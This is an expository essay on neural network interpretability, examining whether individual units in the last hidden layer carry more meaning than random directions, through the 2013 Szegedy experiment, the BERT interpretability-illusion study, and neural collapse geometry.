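# Units and random directions in the last hidden layer of neural networks

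## Units, directions and the space they span

An artificial neural network is a computer model that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", by passing numbers through layers of simple elements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* article calls these elements units, the analogues of neurons, and calls the strengths of the connections between them weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody decides in advance what a unit in the middle of the network will represent, so researchers who wanted to know what a network had learned began inspecting these units one at a time, looking for the inputs that activate each one most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that this method gave equally interpretable results for random mixtures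 of units, and inferred that meaning lies in the space the units span. Whether the inference holds depends on some geometry and on what "meaning" includes.

### The last hidden layer

The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) explain in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a network without hidden layers has no internal representation, so the coding that the outside world provides has to suffice. Hidden units stand for neither inputs nor outputs, so training never specifies what their values should be (Smolensky, 1988).

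Each unit of a hidden layer takes a value, called its activation, for a given input x. These values, listed in a fixed order, form the activation vector φ(x). For a layer of n units, this vector can be treated as a point in an n-dimensional space, the activation space. Two images that the network processes similarly are close together in this space.

The last hidden layer matters most here because so little happens after it. For each class k (cat, dog, and so on) a standard classifier holds a list of weights w_k and a constant b_k, and computes the score of the class as

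z_k = ⟨w_k, φ(x)⟩ + b_k

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The output scores are therefore a linear function of φ(x), apart from the constant. A final function, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order. By this stage, φ(x) must contain whatever the network has computed about the image in a form that weighted sums can extract. Each w_k is a vector in activation space and need not point along any one unit's axis.

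### Directions and rotations

A unit is one coordinate of the activation vector φ(x). Unit i corresponds to the vector e_i, which has a 1 in place i and zeros everywhere else, so the unit's activation is ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩. A direction is any vector v of length one, and the score of an input x along v is ⟨φ(x), v⟩. Each e_i is therefore a direction, but most directions put some weight on every unit.

A random direction is one that the researcher draws without regard to the data, usually so that all directions are equally likely. In a layer of 4,096 units, such a direction typically puts a weight of about 1/64 on any one unit, so no unit dominates the mixture because of its weight. A unit can still dominate if its activation varies much more than the others'. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, notes that one unit's activation may vary by tenths and another's by tens. When both have similar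 weights, the second largely determines which inputs score highest.

The span of a set of vectors is everything one can reach by scaling them and adding them together. The n units of a layer span the whole n-dimensional activation space. A basis is a set of vectors that spans the space with none to spare; the units supply one basis, the native one, and there are infinitely many others. A rotation, Q, replaces one set of perpendicular axes with another while keeping every distance and angle between activation vectors. (Strictly, mirror images count as well.)

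The literature uses these terms more loosely. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use "unit" for any single number computed from the input, including linear combinations of neurons. The word "feature" is used even more loosely. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), it can mean an individual neuron, a direction in activation space, or an element of a dictionary that a second model has learned from the activations, and each usage carries its own assumptions about what makes something interpretable.

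For example, suppose a layer has two units, a photograph of a cat produces the activations (4, 1), and a photograph of a dog produces (1, 4). The direction (0.6, 0.8) has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The cat's score along this direction is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, and the dog's is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8. This direction and the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) form a rotated pair of axes.

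| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Along (0.6, 0.8) | Along (−0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 1 | 3.2 | −2.6 |
| Dog | 1 | 4 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

The cat scores highest on unit 1, and the dog scores highest along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A researcher who looked only at the top image on each axis would therefore describe the two axes differently. Rotating the axes doesn't change the distance between the images, which is √(3² + 3²) = 4.24 in the original coordinates and √(0.6² + 4.2²) = 4.24 in the rotated ones.

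The network's output also stays the same if its weights are rotated along with the activations. Say the network tells cats from dogs with the weights (1, −1), which give the cat +3 and the dog −3. The rotation turns these weights into (−0.2, −1.4), which again give +3 and −3 when applied to the rotated coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) states the general version for word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model. Applying any invertible linear transformation M to the embedding and its inverse to the weights that follow gives an identical model with entirely different axes.

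This freedom is limited in many networks, where a fixed function sets each unit's negative values to zero. The cat's second rotated coordinate in the table is negative, so it could not be the value of a unit in such a network. When the architecture or the training makes some axes different from other directions, Elhage and colleagues call those axes a privileged basis.

### Reading a unit by its top examples

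To find out what a unit stands for, researchers commonly run a large set of images through the network, sort them by the unit's activation and look at the few that come out on top, the top-activating examples. If these all show white flowers, they label the unit "white flowers". Szegedy and colleagues wrote the procedure as a search, over a set I of images that the network had not seen in training, for

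x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩

that is, for the image x in I that makes the inner product largest. Replacing e_i with any direction v gives the same procedure for a mixture of units, which is what makes units and random directions comparable in the first place.

People who inspect units one by one assume that the units form what Szegedy and colleagues called a "distinguished basis", a set of axes especially useful for extracting meaning. Searching for the images that activate a unit most doesn't test this assumption, because the same search returns a top image for any direction.

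It also assumes that the top of the activation range is representative of the rest, which is false in some known cases. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) divides each neuron's activations into eight equal ranges and counts the kinds of image in each. One of its examples, neuron 136, has snow-related images at the top and dog-related images lower down, so methods that explain only the top activations miss the dogs. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) studies a bias that a model is known to have learned, and finds it in examples from the middle of the range but not in the most activating ones. A masking test in the thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) suggests that activations below the top also matter to the network's predictions. At the last layer of an image network's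 feature extractor, blanking out the activations in the narrow top range changed predictions about as much as blanking out those in several other ranges, though the lowest range had the least effect.

Even when the top examples are typical, they cannot determine how general the label should be. Oikarinen and colleagues say that perhaps the most common way to check a label is to show people highly activating inputs and ask whether the label fits. They give a small example in which this check fails. Six images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron is active only on the three pets. The labels "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score because they fit all three active images, and the check doesn't include the inactive ones. A measure that includes all six images divides the number where label and activity coincide by the number where either occurs, which gives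 "pet" 1 and "animal" 0.5. This matters for any comparison between units and random directions, since a vague enough label will fit the top images of almost any direction.

The reading of a unit also depends on which images the researcher supplied. Wilam treats a neuron's reading as a distribution over a population of inputs that someone chose, and he objects to both of the usual choices. Hand-written templates fix factors that nobody declared, and nobody can describe the population that samples of real text represent. His own experiments concern computer code, but photographs raise the same difficulty, since a researcher whose set contains no violins will not identify any unit as a violin unit.

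### Local and distributed codes

The habit of reading units rests on an older idea of how networks might store concepts. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called a representation local when the network uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element takes part in representing many entities. They granted that local schemes are easier to understand, but warned that people who build such a network by hand may only think they understand it, because knowing the parts often gives an illusory understanding when the network's behavior depends on the entire pattern of interacting influences.

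Whether a code counts as local or distributed depends on which concepts one has in mind. Elhage and colleagues borrow an example from neuroscience with sixteen stimuli, four shapes in four colours. A fully local code needs sixteen units, including one for red triangles and one for red squares. Eight units are enough if four represent the shapes and four the colours, and four units are enough if each stimulus has its own combination of units switched on and off. The eight-unit code is distributed for red triangles, which take two units to represent, but local for redness, which has its own unit. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto likewise define "distributed" as a many-to-many relation between two kinds of thing, such as concepts and neurons.

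Whether a concept has its own unit also depends on the axes. If a rotation mixes all the axes of the eight-unit code, redness no longer has its own unit, but it still has a direction, and a weighted sum can read it off exactly as before. Elhage and colleagues note that all codes that give separate concepts perpendicular directions are equivalent for a linear readout. A concept can therefore be spread over every unit in the layer, which makes the individual units hard to interpret, and still have a single direction in the space.

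*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) points out that a network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot give each concept its own perpendicular direction. Some directions must then overlap, which researchers call superposition, and single units become polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input.

A real network can use both localist and distributed codes. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) reports that networks with an otherwise distributed code can contain units whose activations for one class are clearly separate from their activations for everything else, so the activation of such a unit shows whether the class is present. Some of these units are selectively on for their class, and others are selectively off. A theoretical study of spiking neurons, *Optimal localist and distributed coding of spatiotemporal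 spike patterns* (2018), concludes that either code can be optimal, depending on the task, the layer and the size of the network.

Showing that a unit is local is harder than finding one that looks local. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014), a paper on brain recordings, explains that a cell that codes for one high-level concept will respond to very few stimuli, and that showing it codes for nothing else would require presenting a large fraction of all the concepts the subject knows. An experimenter can at least show an artificial network millions of images, but the same requirement applies, and a page of top-activating examples does not meet it.

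### Three questions about meaning

To say that meaning lies in the units, or in the space, may be a claim about information, about readability or about dependence.

The claim about information concerns what one could in principle recover from φ(x), and a rotation does not change that. Anything one can compute from φ(x) one can also compute from the rotated vector by first undoing the rotation. For weighted sums, it is enough to rotate the weights, as in the case of the cat and the dog. The units together therefore contain the same information as any other complete set of axes. This follows mathematically, so no experiment on top-activating images could have shown otherwise.

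An axis is readable if the inputs that score high on it share something a person can name. A further question is whether units are more readable than other directions. Rotation can change readability. If each unit in a layer stands for one nameable concept and a rotation mixes the axes thoroughly, all distances stay the same, and so do the outputs if the weights are rotated to match, but people may no longer be able to make sense of the axes.

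A network depends on a unit or direction if its own computation uses it. One way to test this is to remove the unit or direction and see how the output changes. In the example with the weights (1, −1), setting unit 1 to zero changes the cat's activations to (0, 1) and its score from +3 to −1, so the network now classifies the cat as a dog. Removing the component along (0.6, 0.8) instead leaves both animals correctly classified. The most destructive choice is to remove the component along the direction of the weights, an equal mixture of unit 1 and the negative of unit 2. This sends both images to the same point, (2.5, 2.5), so no later step could tell them apart.

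Evidence on one of these matters does not settle another. A third unit in the same layer might be active for every outdoor photograph but have an output weight of zero for every class. It would carry information and be easy to interpret, yet deleting it would change no score. The same problem arises with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property of the input from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cautions that such methods do not in general give causal evidence about a concept's role in the computation. Conversely, a unit that is active for both cats and car bonnets, with large output weights for both classes, would be hard to name, but deleting it would change both scores substantially.

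*In Search of Grandmother Cells* still treats the match between single neurons and single concepts as a fundamental question, although Wilam describes reading neurons directly as the oldest tool of interpretability, one that researchers have largely left behind for probes and other models trained on the activations. Szegedy and colleagues drew a conclusion about where the information is, but their only evidence was how the top-activating images looked, which bears on how readable units and directions are.

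## The 2013 experiment and the conclusion drawn from it

Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper in December 2013, and it appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2014. Most of it concerns adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies after a change too small for people to notice. The part about units is much shorter, and its evidence is sixteen rows of images.

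### The two searches

In older computer vision systems a single feature, such as a histogram of colours, was often easy to interpret. Szegedy and colleagues explain that earlier researchers had applied similar reasoning to neural networks, treating each hidden unit as a feature and looking for the images that activate it most. The 2013 experiment runs this search for individual units, maximising ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩, and then runs it again with a random direction v in place of the unit's axis:

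x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩

Strictly, each search returns a single image. The authors relax the search for units to include images that come close to the maximum, so each unit gets a row of images. They show similar rows for the random directions.

They did this for two networks. For a network trained on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, they searched the MNIST test set. For AlexNet, which was trained on the photographs of ImageNet, they searched the ImageNet validation set. They show four units and four random directions for each network, and they caption each row with a description of what the unit or direction is sensitive to.

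| MNIST, units | MNIST, random directions | AlexNet, units | AlexNet, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower round stroke | upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke | white flowers | white, spread flowers |
| upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke | lower left loop | postures | white dogs |
| left, upper round stroke | round top stroke | round, spiky flowers | spread shapes |
| diagonal straight stroke | right, upper round stroke | round green or yellow objects | dogs with brown heads |

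It is hard to tell from these captions alone which ones describe units. "Dogs with brown heads", which describes a random direction, is more specific than "postures", which describes a unit. Among the MNIST captions, one for a unit and one for a random direction each contain an "or".

The strength of the claim varies within the paper. In the abstract, Szegedy and colleagues find "no distinction" between individual high-level units and random linear combinations of them. In the section on units, they write that "any random direction" gives similarly interpretable properties, but in the more formal version that follows they claim only that "many" of the images found this way are related in meaning. From this they draw a conclusion about method, that the native basis is no better than a random one for inspecting φ(x). They are more tentative about the broader conclusion, writing in the introduction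 that it "seems" that the entire space of activations contains "the bulk of the semantic information", though they omit "the bulk of" in the abstract.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also says that the result calls into question whether networks disentangle factors of variation across coordinates. A network that did so would have a separate coordinate for each independent way in which images differ, such as colour or pose. The paper does not claim that units are meaningless, or that a network would compute equally well along other axes.

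### Missing controls and details

Szegedy and colleagues don't say how many units and directions they looked at, or how they chose the sixteen rows. This matters a lot with samples this small. If people could make sense of only 60% of random directions, four directions drawn at random would still all be readable about one time in eight (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). If Szegedy and colleagues instead picked the clearest rows from a larger number, the rows show that some random directions are readable but can't be used to estimate how many.

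The paper also reports no blind rater, meaning someone who judges the rows without knowing which come from units. It has no control set of randomly chosen images to show how coherent a row can look by chance. The paper has better safeguards for its adversarial examples. The authors state that they chose the displayed AlexNet examples strictly at random, and they compare the altered digits with digits distorted by random noise.

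"Intriguing properties of neural networks" does not describe how the random directions were sampled. The usual method makes each weight equally likely to be positive or negative. If all the weights and activations were positive, images that activate many units at once would tend to score highly along every direction, so different directions would tend to select the same images. The paper also doesn't identify the AlexNet layer, defining φ(x) only as the activations of "some layer", although the introduction refers to the last feature layer and the abstract to high layers.

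It is unclear which network produced the MNIST rows. The text calls it convolutional (it applies the same small filters across the whole image), but the paper's list of MNIST architectures contains only a fully connected network and a classifier built on an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input). In the part on adversarial examples, the authors also write that they have no results for convolutional MNIST models yet. Either that remark covers only the adversarial tests and they left the convolutional network off the list, or "convolutional" is a mistake.

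The paper also lists a third network, QuocNet, which has about a billion parameters and was trained on roughly 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. The authors use it for adversarial examples but show no unit results for it. Such results would have helped to show whether the finding depends on training to recognise fixed classes. The abstract refers to "various methods of unit analysis", but the paper uses only one, the search for top-activating images.

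The authors acknowledge that top images give some insight into how φ treats a particular subset of inputs but do not explain its behaviour on the rest.

### The comparison with word vectors

Szegedy and colleagues support their conclusion with a result about word vectors (word embeddings), which a small network learns from the words that appear near each word in text. Mikolov and colleagues had shown that arithmetic on these vectors recovers analogies, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". Szegedy and colleagues call this a "similar, but even stronger conclusion". They add that word vectors are well-defined only up to a rotation, so their individual units are unlikely to contain semantic information.

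The argument from rotation is sound, and the freedom is in fact larger than they say. In a common type of model each word has two vectors, α and ρ, and the probability that words w and u occur together is

P(w, u) = σ(⟨α_w, ρ_u⟩)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The model uses the vectors only through their inner product. Suppose α_w is (1, 2) and ρ_u is (3, 1), which gives 3 + 2 = 5. If one doubles the first entry of every ρ and halves the first entry of every α, the vectors become (0.5, 2) and (6, 1), and the inner product is still 5. This is an instance of the freedom that Elhage and colleagues described, and *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) notes that it leaves every probability in such a model unchanged.

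Doubling an entry stretches the space rather than rotating it, so it changes the angles and distances between words. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) centre their criticism on this in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*. Some transformations that leave the training objective unchanged still change the results of the usual word tests, so one set of vectors may beat another on a test largely because of an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions. The orientation of the space is also arbitrary in practice. *Word Embeddings* (2020), a study of how stable such vectors are, describes it as random on every run, so researchers compare runs using quantities that a rotation does not affect, such as the cosine of the angle between two words.

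For word vectors, one can argue from the training objective alone that a unit is no more meaningful than a random direction. This argument does not work for AlexNet because its hidden layers set each unit's negative values to zero, so rotating the activations before that step changes what the network computes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) explains that functions of this kind break the rotational symmetry of the space, so one might expect training to arrange the activations around the units' axes. Experiments on image networks are therefore needed to determine whether their axes are arbitrary.

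The analogies are also evidence about particular directions rather than random ones. The text determined the direction from "man" to "king". Its usefulness shows that meaning can lie along a direction that mixes many units, but most random directions could still be unreadable.

### From the images to the conclusion

The sixteen rows are used to argue that the units are not a special basis for meaning. If they were, mixing them at random should spoil the meaning, and the top images for random directions should look less coherent than those for units, but the two sets look equally coherent.

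The argument also assumes that the inspection method would have shown a difference if there were one. Szegedy and colleagues do not defend this assumption, and it's easy to describe a layer for which it is false. Suppose a layer has three units, one for flowers, one for dogs and one for cars. Each photograph shows one of these things and activates only the matching unit, by some amount between 0 and 10. Every unit stands for exactly one concept, so these units are as special as units could be.

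The direction (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) has length one and mixes all three units. The strongest dog photograph scores 6.4 along it, the strongest flower 6 and the strongest car 4.8. Any dog photograph with an activation above 9.375 therefore scores higher than every flower and every car. If the collection contains ten such photographs, the top ten images are all dogs, and a viewer would reasonably caption the row "dogs". Real mixtures are messier, because real layers have thousands of units and most photographs activate many of them. But the example shows that coherent rows for mixed directions don't rule out units with one clean meaning each.

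The premise can also fail because people are very good at finding something that random objects have in common. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, a set of slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014, raised this objection and cited an experiment in which random lists of words led people to suggest themes such as "related to motel service". The speaker asked how much meaning people would find in an equally large set of images chosen at random, a control that the original paper lacks. Ryan Tibshirani, a member of the audience, suggested that the images for units might be more prototypical than those for random directions. Judging only whether a row of images has a theme would miss this difference.

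One can state the problem in terms of probabilities. Let E be the observation that both kinds of row look coherent. How strongly E counts against special units depends on the ratio

P(E | units are not special) / P(E | units are special)

If people can find a theme in nearly any row, both probabilities and their ratio are close to 1, so E should hardly change anyone's mind. A stricter test that unrelated images usually fail could give a ratio well above 1.

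Even a strict test of this kind would not show whether the network depends more on its units than on other directions, because Szegedy and colleagues did not remove or alter any unit to see how the output changed.

I think the experiment supports a narrower but still important conclusion. Researchers had been treating a coherent row of top images as a sign that they had found a meaningful unit. If random directions often produce rows that look just as coherent, such a row is weak evidence that the unit is special. Showing that it is special requires comparing it with other directions.

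### How others repeated the claim

Many readers took the conclusion as established. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* (2014), a popular report on a data science site, stated as fact that the space contains the semantic information. It then explained that "random distortion of the originals can also be correctly classified", which does not follow and seems to confuse the two halves of the 2013 paper. It also described the two experiments as one, in which a network was trained on MNIST and tested on ImageNet. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) cited Szegedy and colleagues as showing that looking for meaningful features need not give more meaningful images than looking for any features, and repeated the comparison with word vectors.

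The 2014 slides presented the result as less novel and, if anything, as a vindication of the distributed representations of earlier decades. According to the slides, the network has no "white flower" cell, just as the brain has no grandmother cells. This claim is stronger than the evidence supports, since one of the units in the paper does have white flowers as its top images.

*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating images that show what parts of a network respond to, gave a more qualified account. It discussed the 2013 finding alongside the later Network Dissection study, which had found units interpretable more often than random directions. It reported experience broadly consistent with both, in that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than units did. The article gives no count, but it states that its examples of random directions were hand-picked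 for interpretability. The 2013 paper does not report how its examples were chosen.

Some later summaries made the claim stronger. Bird lists Szegedy and colleagues among authors who "find no alignment" between neurons and single ideas. But Szegedy and colleagues found both units and random directions readable when they compared them, and never measured how well either matched a concept. Other accounts left out the findings about units. When ICLR named the paper runner-up for its Test of Time award in 2024, its announcement mentioned only the adversarial examples.

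Researchers still argue for studying the whole activation space. Barez and colleagues give distributed representations as a reason to do so, but they credit work from 2022 onwards rather than the 2013 experiment. They are also interested in directions that are supposed to correspond to concepts, rather than random ones. They expect that strengthening or suppressing such a direction will change the model's behaviour in ways related to its concept.

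In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption, which they describe as still common, that the axes in language models are arbitrary. They reject the inference that units cannot be meaningful because each responds to many unrelated inputs, a shortcut similar to the one taken in 2013. They argue that a unit may respond to several things and still favour some kinds of information more than a random combination of units would.

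## Blind annotation of random directions, and why their top examples look alike

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) compared units with random directions again, using sentences and a language model instead of the photographs and image classifier of the 2013 experiment. It also added blind raters and randomly chosen examples as controls. The researchers found patterns about as often for random directions as for units. The patterns also changed when they searched a different collection of text, which is why they called the apparent meanings an illusion.

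### The annotation experiment

BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into activation vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a version with 768 units in its final layer, without further training. They represented each sentence x by a single vector φ(x), the final-layer activations at a marker that BERT adds to the start of every sentence. They computed this vector for 624,712 sentences from four collections of text.

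| Corpus | Contents | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| QQP | Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 |
| QNLI | Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 |
| Wiki | A random sample of English Wikipedia | 203,736 |
| Books | Sentences from online novels | 198,085 |

For each unit or random direction v, the researchers ranked the sentences of a corpus by ⟨φ(x), v⟩ and kept the top ten. As a control, they also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators then recorded any pattern they saw in each set. The annotators, who seem to have been the researchers themselves, knew which corpus the sentences came from but not whether the set was top-activating or random. A pattern could be any property shared by at least three of the ten sentences, such as a topic, a phrase or sentence length.

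| Type of set | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 20 of 25 (80%) | 2 | 3 | 6.8 |
| Random directions | 27 of 33 (82%) | 6 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) | 11 | 14 | 5.1 |

The random sentences show how easily people find themes in unrelated material, which was the 2014 reading group's worry about the 2013 images. The two annotators each judged 29 random sets and found a pattern 19 times out of 58, or about a third of the time. At least one of them saw a pattern in 15 of the sets. An experimenter working alone will therefore be fooled fairly often by such sets. But this isn't enough to explain the results for the top-activating sets, where both annotators found a pattern in the same set about six times as often as they did with the random ones.

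The samples are too small to show that units and random directions are equally readable. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 22 percentage points in favour of random directions to about 19 points in favour of units, so units could have a moderate advantage that this experiment did not detect. The results for single corpora are even less certain. In Books, for example, both annotators found patterns for three of six units and two of six random directions.

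The criterion was also generous, since both annotators had to find at least one pattern, but not necessarily the same one. Many of the patterns were broad, such as "nature", "quoted speech" or "very long sentences", though others were quite specific, including Windows 8 and the populations of places.

### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi and colleagues begin their paper with neuron 221 in the final layer. The Quora questions that most strongly activate it ask about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. A researcher who had only this corpus might label the neuron "song titles", or decide that it responds to the way people phrase such questions.

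In QNLI, the top sentences begin with a date and report an event unrelated to songs, such as talks about a new stadium for Everton in 2006 or an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In Books, they describe people handling objects, such as one person pulling a document out of a briefcase and another taking a walkie-talkie out of his coat. All three searches used the same neuron in the same network. Each corpus gave a consistent pattern, but a label based on one would not have predicted the top sentences in the others.

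Neuron 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four corpora, after merging descriptions that meant the same thing. This average is hard to interpret precisely, because the 25 sets for units in their results are divided among the corpora (5, 8, 6 and 6), which leaves it unclear how many units they annotated on more than one corpus. They found the illusion equally common among units and random directions, and an informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested that it also occurs earlier in the network.

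### Why each corpus gives a different pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes: the corpora occupy different regions of activation space, sentences close together in that space tend to have similar meanings, and annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

A linear classifier trained on φ(x) identified which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy, and a two-dimensional map of the activations showed a separate cluster for each corpus. The sentences farthest along v in one corpus therefore come from a different part of the space than those farthest along v in another, so there is no reason for the two groups to be about the same thing.

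This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. The proposed explanation for their existence is "local semantic coherence", meaning that a sentence's nearest neighbours in activation space resemble it. If the top ten sentences along v all come from one neighbourhood, they will have something in common, whether or not v itself represents anything.

They distinguish three ways in which a network might represent a concept such as mathematics:

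- If mathematics is a global concept, there is a direction along which sentences about mathematics become more common wherever one starts.
- If it is a dataset-level concept, there is such a direction, but it works only within the region that one corpus occupies.
- If it is a local concept, sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads to more and more of them.

A list of top examples can look the same in all three cases. To find out whether the annotators' patterns were local, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared two sets of inner products. One set measured how close each top sentence was to its ten nearest neighbours in the full 768-dimensional space, and the other measured how close the top sentences were to each other. They made a histogram of each set and calculated the overlap

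L = Σ min(h₁(i), h₂(i)) / Σ max(h₁(i), h₂(i))

where h₁(i) and h₂(i) are the heights of the two histograms in bin i. L is 1 if the histograms are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Its average was 0.026 for directions that the annotators considered meaningful and 0.010 for meaningless ones (p = 0.0004).

This supports the local explanation, but less firmly than the p-value suggests. Both averages are close to zero. The paper also acknowledges that high overlap alone cannot distinguish local from global concepts, and it rules out global concepts only for directions whose meaning changes between corpora. It is also unclear which directions counted as meaningless. The paper gives an average for meaningless directions in Wiki, although both annotators found a pattern in every top-activating set from that corpus.

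BERT does seem to have some global directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences of each corpus into five equal groups by a unit's activation, then checked whether the frequency of each of 915 common tokens (words or symbols) rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. By chance, about 1.7% of unit-token pairs would show such a trend. In single corpora, between 23% and 30% of pairs did. 1.9% showed it in all four corpora, whereas chance would give less than one in ten million if the corpora were independent.

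The tokens that most often behaved this way included the quotation mark, "can", "is" and "that". Nobody would identify such a unit by reading ten sentences. A direction could also combine ten global concepts, and its top ten sentences could then contain one example of each and show no pattern. The paper reports the token test only for units, so we cannot tell from it whether units carry global concepts more often than random directions do.

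A few unusual sentences also appear in many of the lists. In QQP, 4,551 different sentences fill the 7,680 places in the top-ten lists of the 768 units. The 1% of sentences farthest from the others take up 48% of the places, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric takes up 56 places. Several units therefore seem to respond to nested quotation marks because their lists share many sentences. But the illusion persisted without the most distant 1% of sentences, and even without the most distant 10%.

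Annotators varied a great deal in how many patterns they found. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions. The authors conclude that some patterns may come more from an annotator's imagination than from the sentences.

### Ten classes along a random direction

Clusters alone can produce coherent top examples. For example, suppose a layer represents ten classes of 1,000 images each, and a researcher scores all 10,000 images along a random direction. Suppose also that the ten class means behave like independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). On average, the highest class mean is then 1.54, the second highest is 1.00 and the third is 0.66.

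The images of a class scatter around their class mean. If this scatter is also normal, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the tenth-highest image in the top class will be about 2.34 standard deviations above the mean of that class, at

1.54 + 0.3 × 2.34 = 2.24

An image from the second class can enter the top ten only by beating this score, which is (2.24 − 1.00) / 0.3 = 4.13 standard deviations above its class mean. This happens about 1.8 times in 100,000, so we expect about 0.02 such images among the 1,000 in the second class. The top ten images will almost certainly all belong to one class, and a person looking at them will see an obvious theme.

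The result depends on the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between class means. The table gives the expected make-up of the top ten examples for three values of this ratio, with the class means at their average positions.

| Spread within each class | From the top class | From the second class | From the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.98 | 0.02 | Less than 0.001 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
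| 2 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

Classes mix when the spread is 1, but nearly eight of the ten images still come from a single class. That would easily satisfy the BERT experiment's rule that a pattern must fit at least three of ten examples. Even with a spread of 2, almost half the images share a class.

Individual directions would vary around these averages. For about one random direction in seven, the two highest class means will be within 0.1 of each other. With a spread of 0.3, about three of the top ten images for such a direction would come from the second class, and an annotator might write a caption with an "or" in it, like two of the MNIST captions from 2013. Across all random directions, roughly one top image in ten comes from outside the top class on average at the same spread.

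The effect persists with more classes. The ImageNet validation set, which Szegedy and colleagues searched for AlexNet, has 1,000 classes of 50 images each. The two highest of 1,000 standard normal draws average about 3.24 and 2.95. If the class means sit at their average positions and scores within each class have a spread of 0.3, about eight of the top ten images would come from the top class. The rest may well look similar too, because real class means aren't independent. For example, ImageNet has classes for many dog breeds, and a direction that gives one breed high scores is likely to give similar breeds high scores.

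The direction's randomness matters to the calculation only because it determines where the class means fall. Any unit whose class means are spread out in the same way will also have coherent top images. Coherent top images for a unit therefore show that the layer groups images by class, which would be true even if the unit's axis had no special role.

### Neural collapse

The calculation assumes that examples of the same class lie fairly close together compared with the distances between classes. This is likely in the last hidden layer of a classifier, because each class must end up with different output scores. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found that classes keep tightening long after the network has learned to classify nearly all its training images correctly, which they called neural collapse. They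 trained 480 models from three families of network on seven image datasets.

During neural collapse, the activation vectors of the training images in each class gather around the class mean. The class means, measured from the average of all the classes, approach equal lengths, and the angles between them approach equality. The output weights w_k of each class also line up with its mean, and the network comes closer to always choosing the class whose mean is nearest to the image's activation vector.

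To see how this bears on the ten-class example, one needs to compare the scatter within classes with the distances between them. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured this by the ratio

R = E‖φ(x) − μ_y‖² / E‖μ_k − μ‖²

where E denotes an average, μ_y is the mean of the class that x belongs to, μ_k is the mean of class k, and μ is the average of the class means. Along a random direction in an n-dimensional space, the expected variance is 1/n of the total variance, both within classes and between them. The two factors of 1/n cancel. The typical spread in the ten-class example therefore corresponds to √R, so a spread of 0.3 means that R is 0.09, and a spread of 1 means that R is 1.

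The regular arrangement of the class means also justifies treating their scores as normal draws. If C class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them, their scores along a random direction behave like C independent normal draws minus the average of those draws, up to a common scale. Subtracting the average shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking of the classes stays the same.

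This connection between neural collapse and coherent top images is an inference from the geometry. Papyan and colleagues measured class means, within-class variation and output weights, but did not report what people see in the top images along random directions.

The inference is limited because collapse happens on the training images, and Szegedy and colleagues searched images that the networks had not seen. Hui and colleagues trained several kinds of network on five image datasets and found that R on test images never became negligible, even when it came close to zero on the training images. Training a network on more images made the test classes tighter but left the training classes looser when training stopped.

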